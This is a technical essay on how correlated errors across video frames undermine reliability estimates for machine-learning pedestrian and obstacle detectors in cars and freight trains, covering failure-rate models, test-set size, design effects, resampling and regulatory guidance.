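The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for instance because its perception is too limited. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the standard's process requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test how the system responds and estimate how likely unknown dangerous scenarios are. Low sun or an unfamiliar truck would be such a condition. The guidance is high-level, so developers must work out the details for each system, including how many misses to tolerate and over what period.

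*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, lists requirements for a pedestrian detector that limit the percentage of false negatives per frame but not how long a pedestrian can go undetected. A detector could meet them while missing the same pedestrian from first appearance to impact, as long as it missed few others.

In a later set of requirements, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), who include some of the same authors, do set a limit for sequences of images. The detector should not miss any object in more than "1 in 5 frames". Their reason is that the camera records 30 images a second and the next component ignores changes that last for a single frame.

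As worded, the limit could apply to every five consecutive frames or to the average over a longer sequence. If it applies to every five, two misses in a row break the rule. If it applies to the average, a ten-second video of 300 frames may contain 60 misses, all of them consecutive. A car travelling at 60 km/h would cover 33 metres in those two seconds. The reason given for the requirement suggests the stricter reading, but a developer could choose the lenient one and still meet the requirement as written.

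Gauerhof and colleagues did not test this requirement because they had no suitable software for evaluating sequences. They also set the distance at which the car must recognise pedestrians at 50 metres, reasoning that it needs about that far to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. But at the deceleration they assume, 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in 25 metres. The mistake is on the safe side, but k depends heavily on such assumptions. At 60 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car covers the extra 25 metres in 45 frames.

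The SMIRK safety case adapts this requirement. It allows at most one miss in any five consecutive images in 99% of sequences, which rules out the lenient reading. However, SMIRK's camera records only 10 images a second, so five images cover three times as long as in the original. The requirement also doesn't limit how the remaining 1% of sequences are distributed. If all pedestrians are in view for equally long, the detector could miss one in every hundred for the entire time they are in view and still pass.

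The tests allow two or more misses in up to 3% of sequences, although the written limit is 1%. On the final test data, the detector alone met both limits, failing in 201 of 152,395 sequences (0.13%). But SMIRK also includes an anomaly detector, which rejects images that differ too much from the training data. With it switched on, 2.3% of sequences failed. The safety case reports that SMIRK meets the requirement, although 2.3% is more than twice the written limit.

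These counts are also some of the clearest evidence that misses cluster. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 80 metres in 210 images, a miss rate of 0.14%. If those misses had been independent, only about three sequences would have contained two or more, not 201. Many of the misses probably occurred as pedestrians entered or left the picture, since the pedestrian detector missed 165 whose outlines touched the edge of the image. A pedestrian cut off by the edge in one image is often still cut off in the next.

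Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting it whatever the later images contain, so misses persist. This raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. The final test used three simulated figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87.

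If the additional failed sequences were distributed like the additional misses, SMIRK failed in about 6% of the sequences that showed the construction worker. That is twice the limit used in the tests and six times the written limit. The overall rate of 2.3% does not show this because it averages over all three types of pedestrian. A requirement would have to limit failures for each type separately, as well as over several frames, to prevent such a result.

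## From errors per frame to failures per hour

Premise 4 is that the hourly failure rate equals the chance of k misses in a row times the number of frames in an hour. This treats every set of k successive frames as a separate opportunity to fail. When errors persist, one long run of misses contains many such sets, so the multiplication counts the same failure many times.

Three error rates per hour of driving are easy to confuse: missed frames, runs of missed frames, and encounters in which the system fails to detect an object in time. The third is the most comparable to a tolerable hazard rate, which limits dangerous failures, but detector tests usually measure only the first.

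### Missed frames and runs of misses

Suppose an object is in view for N frames an hour and the detector misses it in any given frame with probability p. On average, the detector misses it in Np frames an hour, regardless of how persistent the errors are. With N = 36,000 and p = 0.01, that is 360 missed frames an hour.

A run ends when a hit follows a miss. If errors have a short memory, this happens after a share 1 − a of all misses, so there are Np(1 − a) runs an hour. Each run continues from one frame to the next with probability a, so a share aᵏ⁻¹ of runs reach a length of k. The hourly rate of runs of at least k misses is therefore

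R = N × p × (1 − a) × aᵏ⁻¹.

Independence is the case a = p. The table applies the formula to five detectors that all miss 360 frames an hour.

| Persistence, a | Runs per hour | Average length in frames | Runs of at least 5 per hour | Runs of at least 15 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 356 | 1.01 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.5 | 180 | 2 | 11 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 10 | 24 | 8.2 |
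| 0.99 | 3.6 | 100 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.36 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Raising the persistence from 0.01 to 0.9 cuts the number of error runs from 356 to 36 an hour but makes the average run about ten times as long. Runs of at least five frames become more than six million times as frequent.

The rate of runs of at least five frames peaks at about 29 an hour, at a = 0.8. Higher persistence lowers this rate because there are fewer runs of any length. At a = 0.999 there is only about one run every three hours, but runs last 100 seconds on average. Under a requirement that limited only the number of runs, this detector would rank best of the four with persistent errors.

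Taking Premise 4 literally means multiplying the chance of five misses at a = 0.9, which is 0.0066, by 36,000 frames. This gives 236 failures an hour instead of 24, an overcount by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The error is on the safe side and is far smaller than the error from assuming independence.

Raising the frame rate from 10 to 20 frames a second would double the number of runs from independent misses, to 713 an hour. The detector with a = 0.9 would produce about 37 an hour, almost the same as before, if its errors still last the same number of seconds.

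The mean time between misses does not show whether misses cluster. In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (2000), Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi modelled successive executions of a program as a two-state Markov chain. In their model, the mean time between failed executions is the duration of one execution divided by the overall failure probability. For a detector with p = 0.01, this gives 100 frames, or ten seconds, whatever the persistence. If misses are independent, the intervals follow a geometric distribution with that mean. If a = 0.9, 90% of intervals last a single frame and the other 10% average 991 frames.

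N should count each relevant object in each frame, and p should be the miss rate for those objects. A street with 20 pedestrians provides 20 opportunities for a miss in every frame, while an empty road provides none.

### Control software with slowly changing inputs

Reliability researchers met the same problem in the 1990s, in programs that read sensors and adjust a machine many times a second. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) studied two programs written to decide when a nuclear reactor should shut down. When the inputs were unrelated random values, the time between failures matched a constant failure probability. Bishop then let the inputs drift in small random steps, because real sensor readings rarely change much from one cycle to the next. The average failure rate per cycle stayed about the same, but the failures came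 in groups. The longer the program had run without failing, the less likely it was to fail in the next cycle.

The shape of the defects explained this. All 30 that Bishop examined filled connected regions of the input space, so a program whose inputs drift into such a region keeps failing until they drift out. When the inputs change in smaller steps, the periods of failure and success lengthen in the same proportion, so the share of failed cycles stays constant while the number of separate failures falls. A detector whose inputs cross a region of scarce training data behaves much the same way. However, Bishop's programs were fairly simple, and many of their defects were large ones that developers had already found.

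In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues drew two consequences for reliability models. First, engineers must define failure over several successive executions, because the controlled machine can usually tolerate a short burst of errors. Second, they should expect positive correlation between executions, because the inputs follow a trajectory. Bondavalli and colleagues thus accepted premise 2 of the argument for multi-frame voting but rejected premise 3, which assumes independence.

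Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, two members of the group, then looked for a model that needed less data. *The effects of input correlation on the dependability of iterative software* (1995) bases its model on the long-run probability of each outcome and the correlation between executions, which testing can usually supply. For a detector, the equivalent figures would be p and a.

### Counting encounters

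The formula for R treats an hour's worth of objects as one long view of a single object. But each pedestrian is in view for only a few seconds, and the detector may miss that pedestrian from the first frame.

Consider again the pedestrian who is visible at 40 metres to a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car has n = 17 usable images, and k = 15 misses in a row prevent it from stopping in time. A run can begin in the first image, with no hit before it, or in one of the next n − k images after a hit. The chance that the encounter contains such a run is

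P = p × aᵏ⁻¹ × [1 + (n − k)(1 − a)].

With p = 0.01 and a = 0.9, P is 0.0027. If the car meets one such pedestrian an hour, it fails about once in 360 hours. Over the same 17 frames, the formula for R gives 0.0039, which is reasonably close. But at a = 0.99, P is 0.0089 and the formula for R gives only 0.0015, six times too low. When errors are very persistent, most failures begin in the first frame, and the formula leaves these out because it counts only failures that begin with a miss right after a hit.

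The rate of failed encounters is E × P per hour, where E is the number of encounters an hour and P is the share of whole encounters that fail. This holds for any pattern of errors.

Correlation between encounters does not change the average failure rate. Suppose a fleet of cars has 1,000 encounters in a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. The expected number of failures is one, whether the cars meet 1,000 unrelated objects or all pass the same parked truck. In the second case, the fleet has no failures on most days and 1,000 on a rare bad day. Correlation between frames does change the average rate, because it changes P, the chance that an encounter ends in failure.

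This simple approach requires engineers to know more about the world. They need the number of encounters an hour, the mix of objects and conditions, and the time available in each encounter. They also need to observe enough complete encounters to estimate P, including encounters with rare objects.

The rate of hazardous encounters varies widely between applications. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* assumes two events a day for a freight train. For highway driving, Popov and colleagues derived a rate of 197.4 hazards an hour from drone recordings of German traffic. Their broad definition of a hazard includes any situation where a collision could occur within five seconds if the car in front braked and the one behind accelerated. At these rates, a detector with the same failure probability per encounter would fail about 2,400 times as often per hour on the highway.

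### Three modules on a freight train

In their assessment of driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska count encounters rather than frames. The tolerable hazard rate for failing to report an obstacle is 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is less strict than it might be for a passenger train because a collision would endanger fewer people.

In the proposed design, each detection module has two channels with separate cameras. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it fails only if both miss. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. The train has three such modules and brakes as soon as they disagree. It therefore hits an obstacle only if all three modules miss it, and the hourly rate is

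(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is almost 300 times better than the target. For a single module, Gleirscher and colleagues report an hourly rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, but their inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip does not affect the final result.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent across channels and modules. Each module gets one chance to detect an obstacle, so the calculation does not depend on how errors persist from frame to frame. The mathematics is the same as in the argument for voting over frames, with the miss rate of a single channel raised to the sixth power. As a result, the system would meet the target even if every channel missed one obstacle in ten.

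Suppose instead that some share of each module's misses are common to all three modules, and the remaining misses are independent.

| Share of module misses common to all three | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| none | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.075% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| all | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The design fails to meet its target if more than about 0.075% of module misses (one in 1,300) are common to all three modules. To meet the target, all three can miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles. The modules on the train could easily all miss a dark boulder in the shadow of a bridge, or a kind of obstacle missing from all the training data, more often than that.

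Dependence between the two channels inside a module matters far less if the modules are independent of each other. Even if the channels shared nearly a quarter of their misses, which would raise the module's miss probability to about 0.01, the train would still meet the target. But whatever makes an obstacle hard to detect for both channels of one module is likely to make it hard for the other modules too.

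False alarms, which the assessment does not cover, may also bring frames back into the calculation. Any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel processed 10 images a second and raised a false alarm in one image out of 10,000, the six together would produce about 22 false alarms an hour. To run a usable service, the operator would probably have to wait for several detections before braking. Each module's miss probability would then depend on the correlation between frames.

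### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the independence of a module's two channels needs evidence, and they propose a statistical test for it. Engineers run both channels on the same images, and an algorithm identifies the pixels in each image that were essential to each channel's result. The engineers then use a chi-squared test of association to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the sets are related, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. The assessment reports no results from this procedure.

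The test's weakness is that it compares the reasons for decisions instead of errors. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test might find them dependent. Conversely, if one channel relies on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, the test might find them independent even though both might fail in poor light.

Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct. In 100,000 images of different obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% would both miss about 160. If they shared a tenth of their misses, they would both miss about 530, a difference that a chi-squared test would easily detect.

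Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, used the chi-squared test this way on successive runs of one program instead of parallel channels. They counted how often a failure followed a failure, a success followed a failure, and so on, then compared the counts with those expected under independence. In two of the three applications, the outcome of a run depended on one or more earlier runs. The same test would work on a detector's hits and misses. With p = 0.01, two hours of frames would contain on average about seven pairs of successive misses if misses were independent, and about 650 if the persistence were 0.9.

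However, even a test of the three modules' misses themselves would be too weak to rule out a joint miss that happens once in 830,000 obstacles. The proposed pixel test covers only the channels within a module, so the case for independence between modules rests on their different training and software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reject this kind of reasoning for conventional programs. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer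 standard for autonomous systems. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeat the conclusion that such a system is already certifiable.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a weaker condition than independence for redundant sensors in cars. The chance that two subsystems both fail must be at most c times the product of their separate failure probabilities. This allows some correlation, but c can be large. If two subsystems share a tenth of their failures, c is about 3 when each fails with probability 0.04 and about 1,000 when each fails with probability 0.0001. Engineers therefore cannot measure c on mediocre detectors and assume it holds for better ones. If the condition is extended to the three railway modules, the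 limit of 0.075% corresponds to a c of about 290.

### Hourly models for cars

Models of automated driving differ in which event they count. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Fabian Oboril and colleagues count missed frames. They tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of a public driving dataset and looked for misses that could cause a severe collision. They found three, lasting 17 frames in total, or 12.1 missed frames an hour, although they print the unit as errors per second. After allowing for the share of time a car spends in dangerous situations, they estimated a mean time between failures of about 1,500 seconds, or 0.4 hours.

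Counting the three misses instead of the 17 frames would raise this to 2.4 hours. Oboril and colleagues note that one miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses lasting five frames each produce the same error rate, although the consequences differ greatly. They left the duration of errors to later work.

The three misses also give some limited evidence about persistence. If each was a run of consecutive frames, 14 of the 17 missed frames were followed by another miss, which implies a persistence of about 0.82. If the 17 missed frames had been scattered at random over the 25,200 frames, we would expect only about 0.01 adjacent pairs. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate of persistence, but they would be very unlikely if misses were independent between frames.

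The model's fivefold reduction for time spent in safe situations depends on another independence assumption, that perception errors are unrelated to traffic. If all the errors happened in dangerous situations, for instance because the detector performs poorly on stationary vehicles, there would be no reduction.

The 2022 model by Popov and colleagues counts hazards instead. When a hazard arises, the car overlooks it with a fixed probability, so there is no need to assume anything about separate frames. With a probability of 0.0001, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving was almost 2%. A simple multiplication gives much the same answer. Using the lowest accident probabilities in their parameter table, an overlooked hazard leads to an accident about 1.1 times in 10,000, so

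197.4 × 0.0001 × 0.00011 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour.

This adds up to 0.02 over 9,100 hours. The detector's hourly failure rate therefore depends heavily on the last factor, whose value Popov and colleagues assumed because they had no data to estimate it.

Popov and colleagues also varied the average length of the gaps during which the car overlooks a hazard, from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, and found no visible effect on safety. Their model fixes the probability of an accident at the end of a gap regardless of its length, so longer gaps could hardly make an accident more likely. The result therefore need not contradict the simulations in which long gaps caused collisions. If instead only gaps of more than two seconds were dangerous, then under the exponential distribution they use, 8% of gaps would be dangerous at an average of 0.8 seconds and 54% at an average of 3.2 seconds.

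In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divide driving into eight states by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres a second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. This lets them compare the same weakness in different places. If the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000, its chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours is about 0.1%. Overlooking hazards at high speed contributes more to this risk between intersections than within them. A developer could use such a result to decide where to improve the detector first.

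In these experiments, Popov and colleagues assume that the car eventually detects every hazard and that no accident can happen before detection. This excludes objects that are very hard to detect, and even a very small number of them would account for most of the hourly accident rate. If one in a million of the highway hazards in the 2022 model were an object that the car never detected and then hit, the car would have about 2 × 10⁻⁴ such accidents an hour. That is roughly 90 times the rate from all the other overlooked hazards, and 20 times the human benchmark of one severe accident in 100,000 hours.

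## How much a test set of video frames can prove

A test set of 300,000 video frames may show only 1,000 pedestrians, each in hundreds of frames. How well it supports Premise 1, that the miss rate measured on a test set also holds in use, depends mainly on the number of pedestrians. Frames of the same pedestrian repeat much of the same evidence and show little about how the detector will handle anyone else. The test set must also match the mix of people and conditions in use, because a detector could do well on summer streets and still miss many pedestrians in snow.

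### The rule of three

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the rule to a 1983 publication by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models.

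A detector can pass such a test and still have an error rate near the bound. If it fails in one trial out of 1,000 on average, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials in a row. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 trials, as Kaur calculates.

### Three hundred frames of one pedestrian

Suppose a detector made no errors in 300,000 frames, taken from 1,000 encounters of 300 frames each. If every frame were an independent trial, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3/300,000, or 10⁻⁵.

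If frames from the same encounter have correlation r, they are worth fewer independent trials. As with the effective number of frames in voting, the evaluator divides the number of frames by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of frames per encounter. Statisticians call this divisor the design effect and use it for any data that come in groups, such as the neurons of one subject in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020).

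| Correlation within an encounter | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 4 | 75,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 31 | 9,700 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Even a correlation of 0.01 quadruples the bound. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 300. Under the argument for multi-frame voting, that factor would be raised to the power of k, which is about 2.4 trillion for five misses in a row.

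The three middle rows are approximations. Kaur points out that the design effect describes a variance, so putting the equivalent number of trials into a binomial formula is only a rough method. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which for a correlation of 0.5 gives a bound of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the figure in the table. The bound would be only 2 × 10⁻⁵ if half of all misses came from permanently hard objects and the other half were scattered at random, because some of the scattered misses would almost certainly have shown up in 300,000 frames. If the detector instead missed a few pedestrians in half of their frames and never missed the others, the bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻³, as in the table. No other pattern with the same correlation gives a noticeably higher bound, so the rough method is at least cautious when the detector makes no errors in the test.

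More seriously, an evaluator cannot estimate the correlation between misses from a test that had none, so they have to assume a value or take one from another test. The last row needs no such value because it holds for any pattern of errors within an encounter, provided the encounters are independent of each other.

Correlation also matters when a test does contain errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence interval widens with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22.5% wider. Salay and colleagues raised their measured miss rate from 5.2% to 6.7% to allow for sampling error in 1,479 frames. If those frames were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points, and the 1.5-point allowance would be generous. With a design effect of 10, the standard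 error would be 1.8 points, which is larger than the allowance.

### One test set, several effective sizes

The relevant correlation is between misses, and it can differ widely from the correlation between confidence scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) examined a language model's scores on 11,873 questions about short texts. Scores for questions about the same text had a correlation of about zero, but whether a score was among the highest 10% had a correlation of 0.064.

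The effective size of a data set therefore depends on the cutoff. In another experiment, 1,000 rows from a collection of documents estimated the median about as precisely as 217 independent rows would, and the 95th percentile about as precisely as 621. An engineer who changes a detector's confidence threshold changes which frames count as misses, and so has to estimate the correlation between misses again.

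Unequal encounter lengths reduce the effective size further, because long encounters contribute many more correlated pairs of frames. Noonan shows that m should then be the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If half of the 1,000 encounters lasted 20 frames and the other half 580, the ordinary average would still be 300, but the correct m would be 561. With a correlation of 0.5, the test would be equivalent to about 1,070 independent trials instead of 2,000.

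This correction assumes that the length of an encounter is unrelated to the chance of a miss, but in driving the two are often related. A car that waits behind a stopped vehicle records hundreds of frames of an easy object, while a child who runs out from behind a van may be visible in only ten.

### Encounters as trials

An evaluator can avoid correlation within encounters by counting each encounter as one trial. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) does this for a robot that moves among obstacles. It treats each environment as one sample and counts it as a failure if the perception system marks an obstacle's location as free space at any moment of the robot's run. The method then gives an upper limit on the share of new environments with such a failure. This limit holds however errors within a run are correlated, provided the new environments come from the same population as the ones used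 for calibration.

Counting a single bad moment as a failure is too strict for a brake that tolerates short gaps in detection. The evaluator could instead count an encounter as failed only if it contains a run of misses long enough to be dangerous. If there are no failures in 1,000 encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% per encounter. If a car has one encounter an hour and the target is one failure in 100,000 hours, the test needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure, which is the same as the number of frames in the example.

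Fewer test encounters are needed if the obstacle is rare. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) combines a binomial bound on the chance that perception fails with a Poisson bound on how often the car meets an obstacle. If a kind of obstacle appears at most once in 100 hours, perception can fail in one encounter out of 1,000 and still meet the same target. About 3,000 encounters with that kind of obstacle, all without a failure, would be enough to show this.

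Encounters can also share causes. If the 1,000 encounters came from 50 drives, and glare or rain affected every encounter in a drive alike, the test could count as little as 50 trials, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 6%. The number of different pedestrians can also limit what a test proves. The final test of the SMIRK pedestrian braking system covered 152,395 short sequences but only three simulated people. Even if those three were a random sample of all pedestrians and the detector had never failed on any of them, the upper bound on the share of people it fails on would be 63%.

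### Resampling whole videos

When a test contains some misses, evaluators can use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the result is. The simplest version draws frames at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. It scores the new set, then repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the scores shows how far the result might have differed with other test data. When frames are correlated, this spread is too small. A cluster bootstrap draws whole encounters or videos instead, which keeps each run of misses together.

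*RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to detectors of rip currents, the strong currents that carry swimmers away from a beach. Its test set has 9,559 labelled frames, but the paper treats the 71 videos they come from as the true sample size, because detectors tend to succeed or fail on whole videos. The best detector scored 0.715 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.83) on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives more weight to recall. For a simple proportion of about this size, 9,559 independent frames would give a margin of about 0.01 on either side.

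One video, a 150-frame aerial view of a mushroom-shaped plume of sediment, shows why the interval is so wide. Six of the 16 detectors, from two model families, failed to locate the current correctly in any frame, while detectors from another family did fairly well. Most of the simpler networks, which only had to decide whether a current was present, were right in all 150 frames. Because the plume is hard for those six detectors, their errors across its 150 frames count as one failure.

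Other recent studies make similar corrections. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) studies models that predict how a video will continue. Its 27,000 trials come from only 704 videos, so it resamples videos rather than individual trials. Doing so widened the confidence intervals but left the ranking of the models unchanged. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate their main comparisons per recording. They also examine individual frames to see whether the model's confidence is related to its errors, but treat the result only as a description of their data.

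If a long recording has no natural division into encounters, evaluators can resample blocks of consecutive frames, as long as each block outlasts the correlation. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026) measures the quality of reconstructed video this way. The errors stayed correlated for about 6 frames in one scene and 47 in another, so it uses blocks of 15 and 50 frames. Blocks do not help if a hard object is in view for the whole recording, because every block then contains the same error.

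Resampling also fails when a test has no misses. Every resampled set has no misses either, so the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero. The rule of three, applied to encounters, works better in this case.

### Keeping training and test data apart

If a developer randomly splits a video's frames between training and testing, most test frames will have a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The detector may then score well by memorizing the scene. Researchers call this leakage. It makes the score itself too high, so no confidence interval can correct for it.

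*When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) studies leakage in health surveys, where people from the same area may end up in both the training and test sets. It finds that the risk depends on how similar the members of a group are. In those surveys, health outcomes within a group had a correlation of only 0.002 to 0.012. Neighbouring video frames are far more alike, so leakage should be a much greater concern for video.

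The safest split puts all the frames from each drive, and preferably from each location, in either the training set or the test set. If the car passes the same street in both sets, the same trees, signs and parked cars appear in each. Dumitriu and colleagues split their data by video but do not yet have labels for which beach each video shows, so they warn that their results may not apply to new beaches. They also found that the developers of models for an earlier benchmark had used four of the 71 test videos to choose between model versions. They left out these four when comparing the old labels with the new.

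### What aviation guidance requires

Under EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), developers who want approval for learned systems in aviation should check that their data follow the right distribution and are "independently sampled from the input space". Successive video frames do not meet the independence condition.

However, the guidance defines independence more narrowly for the test set, as sharing no data points with the training and validation sets. A developer could meet that definition by training on the odd-numbered frames of a video and testing on the even-numbered ones. The guidance calls for stricter independence in more critical applications but leaves developers to write the requirements.

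Some of the checks that EASA suggests also depend on what counts as a data point. One check divides the operating conditions into cells and counts the points in each. A cell with 300 points may look well covered even if all of them are frames from a single encounter. Another check uses standard statistical tests to compare the data with the expected distribution of altitude or time of day. These tests assume independent observations, so on correlated frames they will reject properly chosen data too often.

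Developers must also provide a bound on how much worse the network could perform in use than in development. Such bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of data points, so counting 300 frames per encounter as separate points would make a bound look about 17 times as tight as it should. Cima and colleagues state that their guarantees assume independent samples in both development and operation. The images a camera captures in flight are not independent, so the guarantee covers the average error over many flights rather than the errors during one approach.

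EASA commissioned the MLEAP consortium to research how developers could meet the agency's objectives. For the *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), the consortium tested ways to judge whether a data set is complete and representative. None could separate the many factors involved, so the consortium concluded that experts still need to interpret the results. The report lists badly chosen data splits among common mistakes, but its recommendations are not binding. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have still not specified which tools and methods developers should use.

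### Measuring how long misses last

To show how long misses last, evaluators need to report how many runs of consecutive misses of each length occurred, and how many encounters contained a dangerous run. They should also mark runs that began before the recording started or continued after it ended. Long runs are the most likely to be cut off this way, and a 20-second clip cannot show all of a 30-second run.

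The number of separate runs of misses limits how precisely persistence can be estimated. A thousand misses in ten runs of 100 frames give an estimate of 0.99, but the estimate is based on only ten events, perhaps with ten objects.

Evaluators also need to estimate persistence separately for each condition. Suppose misses are independent within each condition, with a rate of 1% by day and 30% at night, and a tenth of the frames are from night drives. Pooling all the frames gives a miss rate of 3.9% and a persistence of 0.23. With these figures, the short-memory formula gives a chance of about 0.0001 for five misses in a row, but the true chance at night is 0.0024, about 21 times as high.

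*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem with repeated judgements by language models. It calculates correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, because pooling them would make a model that reliably accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones appear to make strongly correlated errors. A detector's output also stays the same from frame to frame when it is right, so evaluators must calculate correlation separately for frames with an object and frames without one.

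### Why passing a test of independence proves little

A test of independence may give a non-significant result only because there were too few misses. With a miss rate of 1% and 20 misses, about 0.2 of them on average should be followed by another miss if errors are independent. The evaluator would need to see at least two such pairs to reject independence at the usual 5% significance level. If the chance of a miss following a miss were really 10%, ten times the miss rate, the test would fail to detect this dependence about 39% of the time, even though five misses in a row would be 10,000 times as likely as under independence.

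It is better to set a limit in advance and test whether persistence is below it. The study of reconstructed video does this for image quality, treating two methods as equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within a margin too small for viewers to notice. A detector test would need several hundred misses to show that persistence is below 0.02 when the miss rate is 0.01.

Even that would not justify the formula pᵏ. If one object in 10,000 is missed in every frame, persistence rises only from 0.01 to just under 0.02, but five misses in a row become a million times as likely.

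The longest runs are the hardest to measure because they are rare. For one model of correlated data, Noonan calculates that 200 grouped observations are equivalent to 102 independent ones for estimating the 90th percentile and 130 for estimating the 99th. Even 130 independent observations contain on average only about one above the 99th percentile, so any estimate of how often such values occur is very uncertain.

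Extrapolating from short runs of errors can underestimate how often long ones occur. Suppose that nearly all runs have a 0.5 chance of continuing at each frame, but one in 1,000 comes from a permanently hard object and lasts for the whole encounter. A test with 500 runs has a 61% chance of including none from permanently hard objects. An evaluator would then estimate that about 6 in 100,000 runs reach 15 frames. The true figure is about 106 in 100,000, and nearly all of those runs come from the hard objects missing from the test.

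## Ways to get observations that fail separately

Extra frames help only when something relevant to the error changes. An engineer can wait for that change, produce it by altering the view, the input, the network or the sensor, or remove the cause of the error. Each remedy works for only some patterns of dependence between errors.

### Counting a view by how much it adds

The robot of Velez and colleagues, which searches buildings for doors and signs, updates its belief that an object is there after each picture. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, it predicts the detector's next confidence score from a mixture of two models:

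P(score) = α × P(score in the independent model) + (1 − α) × P(score in the history model).

The independent model describes the scores the detector usually gives from each position around real doors and things that are not doors. The history model predicts the new score from the scores the same object has already received. The weight α is the probability that the new view is independent of the earlier ones.

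In the simpler version, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the ordinary Bayesian update. The update's weight, α, rises linearly from 0 at an earlier viewpoint to 1 at 3 metres away. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a door at 0.5, and ordinary updating on the next picture would raise it to 0.9. A picture from the same spot leaves it at 0.5, one from 30 centimetres away raises it to 0.54, one from 1.5 metres to 0.7, and one from 3 metres to 0.9. If the robot keeps taking pictures along a straight 3-metre walk, their weights add up to 1 whether it takes three or three hundred, so a faster camera no longer produces more evidence.

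The second version learns the correlation from data. It uses Gaussian processes, which predict a value at a new point from known values nearby and also state the variance of the prediction. For the history model, the weight is

α = 1 − e^(−γσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the history model's prediction and γ is a constant fitted to training data (6.5 for doors and 5.4 for signs). Close to an earlier viewpoint the variance is almost zero, so α is too, and the new picture adds little. Far from all earlier viewpoints, the variance is large and the independent model takes over.

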